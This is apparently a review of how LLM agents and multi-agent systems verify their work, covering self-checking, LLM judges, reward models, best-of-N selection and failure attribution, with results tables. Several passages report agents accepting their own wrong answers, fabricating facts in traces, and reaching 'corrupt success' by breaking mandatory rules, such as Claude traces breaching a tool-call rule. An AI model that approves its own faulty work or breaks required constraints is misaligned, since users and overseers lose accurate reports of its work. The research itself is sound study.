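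A language model, not a solver, compares the plan with the formula. It goes through the plan one action at a time and, based on the neighbouring actions and the terms from the formula, keeps, moves or removes the action, or adds a missing one before it.

For the task "Heat water, add tea, serve", their example translation is

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

where ∧ means "and". The formula is well formed, but it requires only that each action happens at some point. A robot that served an empty cup, added tea and then heated the water would satisfy it. If the robot performs one action at a time, a formula that requires the right order is

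F(heat water ∧ F(add tea ∧ F(serve)))

The formulas also contributed little to the improvement that Grigorev and colleagues measured, nearly all of which came from the language model's judgement. With Claude as the reviewing model, the full system's plans averaged 9.47 ordering errors. The average rose to 9.80 without the translation into logic and to 16.48 without the language model's review. Even the full system's plans were missing about ten actions each.

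In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and verifying what agents do. They found that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas, like the tea formula above, often fail to capture the intended property.

The Planetarium benchmark tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for such problems. 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% matched the meaning of the original description. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

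GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably translate better. The figures also come from a single benchmark, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. They warn of false assurance, where a checker finds no violation because the formula doesn't describe the property that matters.

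A program can check a formula's syntax, but checking its meaning requires a reference to compare it with. Planetarium has a correct version of each problem, but no reference exists for a new instruction that a planner writes, and if one did, the planner wouldn't need the translation.

The same weakness appears when a language model splits a problem into parts before passing them to a reliable checker. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a preprint with modest experiments, describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model under test had given it the wrong subproblems. Yin also notes that checking the proposed answers doesn't show whether any are missing. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is also one.

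### Early evidence on self-verification

Most tasks have no solver, so agents usually check their own work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-4 does this on problems whose answers a program can reliably check. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of the actions and objects obscured.

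GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The team compared this self-checking with an exact checker, a program that always judges solutions correctly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 100 problems per task.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker reports first error | Exact checker, 25 fresh attempts | Majority of 15 |
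|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Self-checking made results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected right answers and then replaced them with wrong ones. On a separate set of 500 colourings, it accepted 4% of the right ones and 6.5% of the wrong ones. A verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones makes the accepted answers less accurate than the unchecked ones.

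The exact checker helped on every task. Given enough attempts, simply asking GPT-4 again until the checker accepted an answer worked at least as well as telling the model what was wrong, except in Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues concluded that language models should propose solutions and external programs should verify them where possible.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged part of that conclusion in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Self-critique raised accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With an exact checker in place of self-critique, accuracy was 91.5%.

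Much of the improvement came from the wording of the critique prompt. The prompt includes instructions to take each action in turn, find its preconditions in the rules, check that they hold and write down the resulting state. On a larger set with three to seven blocks, the version with the rules and these instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. A prompt with only an instruction to verify the plan by reasoning step by step raised it only to 57.5%.

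The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Blocksworld was also the one task on which GPT-4's self-checking had helped. Bohnet and colleagues studied planning problems whose rules define exactly when each action is legal. Most instructions to executors have no such rules. Even in Blocksworld, the critiques' remaining mistakes were mostly false acceptances.

### What current agents detect

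Newer agents can reread their own reasoning and also run tests and inspect files. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands on a computer. For each run, they found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution and rebuilt that state on a fresh machine. They then ran the benchmark's official tests and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

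The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. They passed about 90% of right solutions (t ≈ 0.90) but detected only 61.4% of wrong ones, so they passed about 39% of those (f ≈ 0.39). When an agent found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. These averages are consistent with roughly a third of first solutions being right. A reported error was much better evidence, since 92.7% of flagged solutions were wrong.

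The agents fixed only 49.4% of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% to 76% across models. Still, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. So GPT-4's failures in 2024 don't show that self-checking is useless for current agents, but an agent's approval of its own answer is still weak evidence that the answer is correct when its first attempt is often wrong.

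Part of the difficulty is that models are lenient towards their own mistakes, as the findings of Lu and colleagues suggested. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning in 17.3% of trials and in another model's reasoning in 44.1%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controlled for how lenient each verifier is in general and how easy each model's errors are to accept. On questions about medical images, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

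*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that errors made by capable solvers are harder to detect, even for verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

Training can improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged solutions much more accurately after training on verification. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a weaker model's complete solutions, then trained the weaker model on those checks and repairs. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on runs that the stronger model had completed alone. The training data included only runs that passed the official tests, so the method could also teach a model to catch misreadings that those tests expose.

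Without such training, an agent may build its own misunderstanding into the tests it writes for itself. An agent that takes "fiscal year" to mean "calendar year" will probably test whether it has the right calendar-year figures, and the test will pass.

### Case A

The outcome in case A depends on which statements the checker has. If it has only the two figures and the calculation, it will find no fault, and a solver with the same information would prove that growth was 15%.

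Suppose the checker also has the company's annual report, which gives 30 June as the end of the fiscal year. If the agent wrote down line 1 of its argument, which states that fiscal years are the same as calendar years, that line contradicts the report, and a solver would return the two statements as an unsatisfiable core.

If the agent left line 1 unstated, there is no contradiction, even with the report, because revenue could by coincidence have grown by 15% in both the calendar year and the fiscal year. A consistency check would therefore pass the answer. A validity check could reject it because the fiscal growth rate no longer follows from the calendar-year figures, but only if the checker notices that a premise is missing.

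Models detect missing material less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by removing material from chains of reasoning. Models detected 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of flaw to look for. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the intact chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. In case A, it might help to ask the checker which assumptions connect the figures to the user's request.

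The same prompt would help less with case B. Growth from €75 million to €84 million is 12% whether or not the note about the unaudited figure is included, so the checker would find no missing premise in the calculation.

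## Checking the quality of the final answer

A grader of final answers compares the answer with a standard for the whole task, usually without looking at how the agents reached it. For the question about European revenue, a grader that has the correct growth rate, 12%, can reject an answer of 15% without knowing anything about fiscal years.

### Ways to grade an answer

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a stored reference answer. This suits numbers and names, but a plain text comparison rejects "12 per cent" when the reference is "12%". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that exact match misses many correct answers from language models. A second method can recover some of them. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) sends an answer to an LLM judge only if it fails exact match, so the judge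 can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance.

The usual way to check code is to run tests on it. SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from GitHub, accepts a fix if it passes the maintainers' tests, which the agent can't see. These tests check what the fix does, not how the agent wrote it. But a wrong fix passes if the tests don't cover its faults, and tests that are too narrow can reject a correct fix.

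When no program can decide whether an answer is correct, a grader can use a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's work on code on three criteria: whether it meets all the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

A reward model is trained on examples of good and bad work to score new work. An outcome reward model scores the final answer, and a process reward model scores each step. Reward models often do poorly on kinds of tasks their training data didn't cover.

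An LLM judge needs no special training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. Such judges can be strict. When *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared one with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, the judge accepted 85% of the answers that people considered right and only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were accurate but underspecified.

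Without a reference answer, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the judge's answer is right. If the judge's answer is wrong, it may reject correct answers. A human-written reference has a milder form of the same problem, because a judge that relies on it alone will mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

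### When a verifier is worth adding

In best-of-N selection, a system produces N candidate answers and a verifier picks one. If each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a system generates five independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct. Picking one at random would still give a correct answer only 60% of the time, so the benefit depends on how well the verifier identifies a correct one.

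Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts, measures the verifier's usefulness better than its accuracy does. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from seven families on nine benchmarks. Each verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than worse ones did. As verifiers became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

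One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training for reasoning also made Qwen models worse at filtering their own answers and better at filtering answers from other model families.

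How much a verifier helps also depends on the task. Verifiers helped most on mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. They helped less on questions of fact, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The question about European revenue has the same problem unless the verifier can open the company's accounts.

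The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may differ for current models. The finding is still a reason not to use the same model as both executor and judge.

### How developers now build judges

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same score. Kwok and colleagues avoid most ties by using information that a standard judge discards. Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. A standard judge keeps only the likeliest one. Kwok and colleagues take the average weighted by probability. For one criterion and one reading of the answer, this is

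R = Σ p(v) φ(v)

where the sum runs over the possible scores v, p(v) is the probability the model gives to each, and φ(v) is its numerical value. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. A standard judge scores both 4. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

The full method uses a 20-point scale, repeats each evaluation eight times and averages over the three criteria. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, a standard judge gave the same score to both attempts in 26.7% of comparisons between a right and a wrong one. The weighted score produced no ties. Averaging over the three criteria raised the share of pairs ranked correctly to 78.3%, from 75–76% with any single criterion. Repetition reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that every evaluation shares.

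A score that breaks ties can still favor the wrong answer. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt checked the new query against the original on the real database, and the other never did. Over 100 evaluations, the standard judge rated the right attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The weighted score on the 20-point scale was higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. That is still better than breaking the standard judge's ties with coin flips, which would favor the right attempt about 56 times.

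The method chooses among many candidates by running a tournament. It first arranges them in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, placing it first in one prompt and second in the other to cancel any bias toward either position. It then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and a top three, this takes at most 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare all pairs. On Terminal-Bench, the tournament selected a correct answer for 66.2% of tasks, compared with 67.4% when all pairs were compared. A single attempt was correct for 52.6%.

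The table compares the verifier's choices with a single attempt and with perfect selection from the same candidates. GPT-5.5 produced the candidates for Terminal-Bench, and three models produced those for SWE-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier for both.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | One attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
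| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gain there was about three tasks. A stronger verifier would probably do better. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the score, a single evaluation ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

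### Rare right answers and human reviewers

For hard problems, people often review whatever the verifier accepts. The number of accepted answers they must read for each right one is

1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

which is the reciprocal of the share of accepted outputs that are right. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to make this number small while rejecting no more than a set share of right answers.

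A proposer and a validator split the judge's work. The proposer searches the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, for possible errors. The validator then decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed serious error is enough for rejection.

Nie and colleagues tested the methods on university competition problems, allowing each to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. A vote over 16 ordinary judgments rejected 38.4% of wrong solutions. The split judge rejected 70.4%, or 89.6% after training the validator. If one solution in 20 were correct and each method kept 95% of the correct ones, a reviewer would read about 13 accepted solutions for each correct one with voting, seven with the split judge and three after training. The rejection rates may be slightly optimistic because the team chose the rejection cutoffs on the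 test problems themselves.

The team also ran the method with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the corrections, so a final result can be right even when some of the work leading to it is wrong.

### Errors inside successful runs

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, looked for "implicit failures" in 1,828 traces of multi-agent systems. These are errors that are visible in the trace but did not decide the outcome by themselves. The traces came from nine configurations, each a system paired with a benchmark. Most used models from 2024 or early 2025, and only 258 runs succeeded. All 223 runs of HyperAgent, a coding system, failed.

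Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The pooled figure for successful runs is slightly low for most of the systems because it includes 23 runs from ChatDev, and Gemini found only one error in all 42 of ChatDev's runs. Without ChatDev, the share is about 59%.

Many of the errors were minor. Failed tool calls made up 24.5%, wrong actions 23.0%, unnecessary actions 16.4%, fabrications 15.3%, incomplete actions 9.1% and reasoning errors 8.6%. The table shows what happened after each error.

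| What followed the error | In successful runs | In failed runs | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 34 | 585 | 20.3% |
| The same agent took another route | 23 | 412 | 14.3% |
| The orchestrator stepped in | 36 | 262 | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 | 38 | 1.4% |
| Later steps built on it | 51 | 485 | 17.6% |
| Trivial, such as a retry or duplicate work | 77 | 1,037 | 36.6% |

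Agents other than the orchestrator almost never corrected one another's errors. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that agents don't check each other's claims unprompted. Later steps built on 23% of the errors in successful runs, compared with 17% in failed ones, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the system fixed its mistakes along the way.

Only 2.8% of the errors, about 85, were labelled "misunderstanding", which covers misreadings of the task, role or constraints. This figure is weak evidence of how often misreadings ruin a run, because the definition excludes any error that decided the outcome. Two people checked 45 traces and both kept 64 of the 73 labels they reviewed, but they found 21 errors that Gemini had not labelled. In one, a web agent searched with a year that contradicted the task, much as in case A.

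### Repairing an error and replaying the run

The team then tested whether the errors mattered. For seven configurations, they took 50 successful and 50 failed runs, restored each run to the point of an error, and continued it both with the faulty step unchanged and with a correction from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The unchanged replay is needed for comparison because a failed run may succeed on a second try anyway.

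In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, OlympiadBench and GSMPlus are mathematics sets, and GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus require research with tools.

| System and benchmark | Failed runs rescued: plain replay | Failed runs rescued: repair | Difference in points (95% interval) | Successes kept in plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% |
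| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% |

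Repair clearly helped in four configurations. In the other three, the interval includes zero, and two of those are the research tasks most like the revenue example.

The large gains are surprising because these errors were labeled as not deciding the outcome. Some of them probably mattered more than their labels implied. The corrections also came from Gemini, a strong model, while many of the runs used a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, so a corrected step may have brought better work into the run as well as removing the error. The experiment did not test this by replacing sound steps with Gemini's versions.

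The last column suggests that some successes were partly luck. When the team resumed successful Magentic-One runs partway through and changed nothing, only 36.7% succeeded again. If a configuration had too few suitable runs, the team generated more until it had 50 successes, which would tend to collect lucky ones.

Errors in the trace can also help choose an answer. In a best-of-N test, Huang, Narechania and Sinha had a language model list each candidate run's errors without seeing the right answer. They gave each error a weight for its type and another for what followed it, and computed

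risk = (sum over errors of type weight × outcome weight) / (number of steps)

In a run's risk score, an invented fact that later steps relied on counts as 1.82 (1.30 × 1.40), and a trivial unnecessary action counts as 0.21 (0.60 × 0.35). On GAIA, choosing the run with the lowest risk gave 24–27% accuracy, compared with 18–21% for a process reward model and 18–20% for a random choice. On GSMPlus, it beat two reward models by only one to three tasks out of 64.

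The team trained a small model with higher rewards for successful runs that had fewer and milder errors. Accuracy rose in six of seven set-ups, but the number of errors per task fell in only three.

### Right answers without cooperation

A system can also reach the right answer without its agents working together as designed. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) examines this problem in adaptive systems, in which an algorithm learns the agents' roles and connections from examples. Jang and Kim trained systems on one subject, such as law, and tested them on others.

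One system trained on legal questions scored 41.8% on science problems, slightly above the 38.9% of a system trained on science. But the agents trained on legal questions were no longer doing their assigned jobs. In one trace, a "Legal Text Extractor" attempted a physics calculation. In another, a "Validator" ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again. An LLM judge classified 59.1% of the failures in 100 logs as problems with roles or communication.

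The team measured this with two scores. Role alignment is high when an agent's output resembles its role description and differs from the other agents' outputs:

role alignment = (similarity to own role) × (1 − average similarity to other agents' outputs)

Connection significance weights each incoming message by how closely the agent's output resembles it, then adds the weight if a judge finds the message useful and subtracts it if not. Neither score was closely related to whether the answer was right, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.12 across the six datasets.

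Similarity of wording is a rough measure, and a legal role will score low on a physics question almost by definition. A simpler experiment by So and colleagues is more convincing. They kept the roles but replaced the connections with ones learned for other subjects, and accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points. The drop was 5.4 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. On most of the other sets, a single agent could apparently do much of the work, so accuracy was a poor measure of whether messages arrived intact. The study used small models without tools. Agents that must share findings from separate searches are more like the MuSiQue case.

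### Does it matter how the system got there?

For many purposes, flaws in how the agents worked don't matter if the final answer is correct. If a program works or a proof checker accepts a proof, a few wasted searches only add time and expense. Penalising every irregularity would also punish agents that explore and recover from mistakes.

The steps an agent takes matter when the task includes rules about them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct end state while breaking mandatory constraints. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores and found that 128 of 140 Claude traces broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. That breach is mostly harmless, but an outcome score would also miss an agent that skipped a required confirmation if the final records were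 correct.

The other reason to care is that the system may have to do the task again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses two measures for repeated runs. For a task that an agent solves with probability p on each independent attempt, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

passᵏ = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and passᵏ is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time has a pass³ of 22%, while one that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass³ of 60%. Running each task only once doesn't distinguish the two agents, because both score about 60%.

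The same model often succeeds at a task in one run and fails in another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks based on aircraft emergencies, and 30.6% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Stronger models may be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of software faults. The share of cases solved in some but not all of three passes was 32–36% with the model Luna and 7–8% with the stronger Sol.

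### Case A

If the reference answer is 12%, exact match catches case A without detecting the misreading, because 15 differs from 12. But someone must have worked out the answer beforehand and read "fiscal" correctly. Having such an answer is normal for a benchmark but rare for a real request.

A judge that sees only the question and the answer cannot detect that 15% is wrong. If it looks up the figures itself, it may make the same mistake and approve the answer. It could catch the error by comparing the user's request with the annual report and the dates of the figures.

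Best-of-N selection depends on the same ability. Suppose again that a model reads "fiscal" as "calendar" in 70% of samples and makes no other mistakes. Among five candidates, at least one is right 83% of the time. A judge that can't tell the two readings apart picks a right answer 30% of the time, and a majority vote picks one 16% of the time. A judge that shares the misreading picks a right answer only if all five candidates are right, which happens 0.2% of the time.

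Even checking against a reference answer can miss an error by coincidence. If fiscal-year growth had also been 15%, the answer based on the misreading would have passed exact match. Running the system several times wouldn't expose the error either if the agent misread the word every time. The error would appear only in a year when the two rates differed.

In case B, an exact-match check on the growth rate passes the answer because 12% is correct. A rubric that required the answer to identify any unaudited figure would catch the problem, but the rubric's writer would need to take that requirement from the user's request.

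## Applying the same checks to each step of a run

In process verification, a verifier checks intermediate outputs during the run so that it can catch an error before later agents build on it. In case A, it would check the retrieval agent's two figures before the writing agent calculates a growth rate from them.

The designer has to decide how to use the verifier's verdicts. A verifier can act as a gate, sending rejected outputs back for another attempt, or as a selector, ranking several candidates for the same step and passing on the best one. A selector always passes on a candidate, even if all of them are wrong. A gate can delay a run that contains no mistakes, because it sometimes rejects correct outputs. If it accepts each correct output with a probability of 95%, independently, it rejects at least one output in about 40% of runs with ten correct outputs.

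The verifier can be an LLM judge, a reward model or a process reward model. It can score each agent's output separately, which catches errors early but takes many calls, or it can score a full round of the system's work at once. Its input can range from the latest output alone to everything the agents have written so far.

### A test on six frameworks

*MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied all of these choices except the first, as its verifiers were always selectors. At each checked point, the system wrote three candidates, the verifier picked one, and the run continued from there. GPT-5-Mini powered the agents and served as the judge. The reward model had 8 billion parameters. The process reward model had 7 billion and was trained on single-model solutions to mathematics problems.

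The team tested six frameworks. In one of them, debate, several agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. AFlow and ADAS use practice questions to search for a good arrangement of agents, which they then keep. MaAS, DyLAN and MAS-Zero can change the arrangement for each question. The test questions came from AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition, and from the information-search part of GAIA.

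The table gives accuracy on AIME24 when the verifier scored each agent's output and saw the full history. Each figure is the mean of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Framework | No checks | Judge | Reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74.1 ± 3.4 | 81.1 ± 1.9 | 71.7 ± 1.4 | 68.1 ± 4.5 |
| AFlow | 65.7 ± 5.1 | 76.4 ± 6.4 | 76.2 ± 6.6 | 74.2 ± 3.0 |
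| ADAS | 62.5 ± 4.2 | 73.3 ± 12.8 | 73.9 ± 8.3 | 68.1 ± 9.6 |
| MaAS | 76.4 ± 6.4 | 80.6 ± 8.7 | 84.0 ± 6.7 | 83.3 ± 4.2 |
| DyLAN | 81.1 ± 5.1 | 85.6 ± 1.9 | 76.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 3.9 |
| MAS-Zero | 37.8 ± 1.9 | 47.8 ± 1.9 | 38.9 ± 1.9 | 33.3 ± 5.8 |

Debate gained seven points on AIME24 with a judge and lost six with the process reward model. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so seven points is about two questions. ADAS gained almost 11 points with a judge, but its scores varied by more than that across three runs.

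The study covered 36 combinations of framework, benchmark and grain. The judge scored highest of the three verifiers in 24 of them. It beat the unchecked system in 29, compared with 22 for the reward model and 16 for the process reward model. Even on the two benchmarks in mathematics, the process reward model's own subject, it beat the unchecked system in only 11 of 24 combinations.

Venkataramani and colleagues think that general-purpose models cope better with the unfamiliar look of multi-agent runs. That may be right, but the judge was also a different and probably stronger model than the two scorers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of verifier. The judge's strength did matter somewhat. Averaged over the six frameworks, accuracy on AIME24 was 66.3% without checks, 71.2% with the older GPT-4o-mini as judge, 74.1% with GPT-5-Mini and 74.9% with FARE-20B, a smaller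 model trained to evaluate answers.

Neither checking each agent's output nor checking full rounds was better in every case, so a developer would have to try both. On AIME25, a judge that checked each agent's output raised MAS-Zero from 35.6% to 42.2%, while one that checked full rounds lowered it to 27.8%. For MaAS, checking full rounds worked better. Venkataramani and colleagues write that debate benefits more consistently from checks on full rounds, especially with a judge, but in their own results debate scored higher with checks on each agent's output on both AIME sets (81.1% against 72.7% on AIME24).

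### How much of the run the judge should see

The team also gave the judge four different amounts of context. The table averages the results over the five frameworks other than debate, which the team did not test in every setting.

| What the judge sees | AIME24 | AIME25 | GAIA | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 73.8% | 64.6% | 20.5% | 1,041 |
| Summary of the history, plus latest output | 73.6% | 62.7% | – | 1,579 |
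| One summary of both | 72.6% | 61.9% | 18.3% | 568 |
| Full history, plus latest output | 72.7% | 58.0% | 21.0% | 3,037 |

The full history took about three times as many tokens as the latest output alone, and the judge did no better with it. On AIME25 the judge did worse, probably because irrelevant text in a long history makes the relevant parts harder to find. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much.

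Mathematics is easier to judge with little context, because a judge can often recheck a line of algebra from that line alone. But a judge can't tell from a pair of revenue figures which years the user wanted.

### Problems the system can't solve anyway

Most of the improvement came from consistency. With checks, frameworks solved questions in all three runs that they had previously solved in only one or two. This rarely happened with questions that the unchecked system had failed three times, and even with the best settings, most of those were still solved in no runs or in only one or two.

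Venkataramani and colleagues call these questions fundamentally unsolvable for the system. That is too strong, because a system that solves a question 30% of the time still fails it three times in a row 34% of the time. But as with best-of-N selection, a verifier can't pick a correct candidate if none of the candidates is correct.

### A scorer that learns from multi-agent runs

The process reward model in that study was working outside its training. Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, trained one on the messages of multi-agent systems instead, without anyone labelling the steps. From each point in a run, the system tries several next messages and plays them out to the end. A run that ends in a right answer earns +1 and one that ends in a wrong answer earns −1. The value of a message is the average reward of the runs that passed through it. When two messages from the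 same point have different values, they form a training pair. The model learns a score V that makes

P(a is better than b) = exp(V(a)) / (exp(V(a)) + exp(V(b)))

high whenever a had the higher value.

The agents in these tests had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved 47.2% of GSM8K problems in a single pass. A search over possible messages, guided by a model trained to score only finished answers, raised this to 68.4%. With the new scorer, the same search reached 82.9%. Both scorers had 7 billion parameters, so some of the gain over the single pass came from using a bigger model. When both scorers had 1.5 billion parameters, the new one led by only two to three points across the four test sets.

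This scorer did benefit from context. When the scorer was given only the messages that the acting agent had sent or received, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K and by 2.2 to 3.5 points on the other sets. A verifier may need training on such histories before it can use them, although the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Scoring a message took 0.16 seconds, compared with 18.94 seconds for an agent to write one. Training the scorer requires tasks whose final answers a program can mark, which rules out most reports.

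### Criteria for each agent's role

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) scores each agent against what a person expects of its role. For mathematics problems, people defined nine agents in advance and wrote criteria for each. For example, the agent that subtracts must receive enough context for the task and return the right result in the right format. The agent that picks out the numbers in a question must find all the necessary ones and leave out the rest.

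GPT-4o scores each output on these criteria. In one example, the answer "9 apples" from an agent doing addition gets full marks for accuracy and format but zero for sufficient context. The verifier combines such scores with the type of subtask, its place in the plan and measures of the agent's uncertainty, for a total of 26 features. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, uses these features to predict whether a person would count the output as a failure.

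The predictions were right 88% of the time on average across four sets of problems, and accuracy fell most when the team removed the criteria scores. That average doesn't separate false acceptances from other errors. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 1,975 GSM8K subtasks, and their agreement was modest (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team kept only the 973 subtasks on which all three agreed, so the GSM8K result covers the clearer half of the cases.

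To estimate whether the whole task will succeed, Sung and colleagues combine the agents' scores. One version gives more weight to agents near the start or the end of the plan:

task score = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

where yᵢ is the verifier's score for agent i and dᵢ is its distance from that end. No weighting was best on every set, and the plain average did steadily well. An average can hide a single bad step, though. Scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.73, although the second output may have ruined the answer. The team also tried taking the lowest score, here 0.2, which would expose it.

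The test excluded all invalid plans, including those that gave a subtask to the wrong agent or contained faulty instructions. The 88% therefore applies to agents working from sound instructions.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Failure attribution means looking for the agent and step responsible for a failed run. It should be easier than checking a run in progress, because the checker has the whole trace and knows the run failed. But the checker must also identify the one step responsible, when many steps may contain errors.

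*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a later verifier fails to catch it as it was meant to, the verifier's step is the responsible one, because the system could still have recovered until then.

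| What the attribution method has | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
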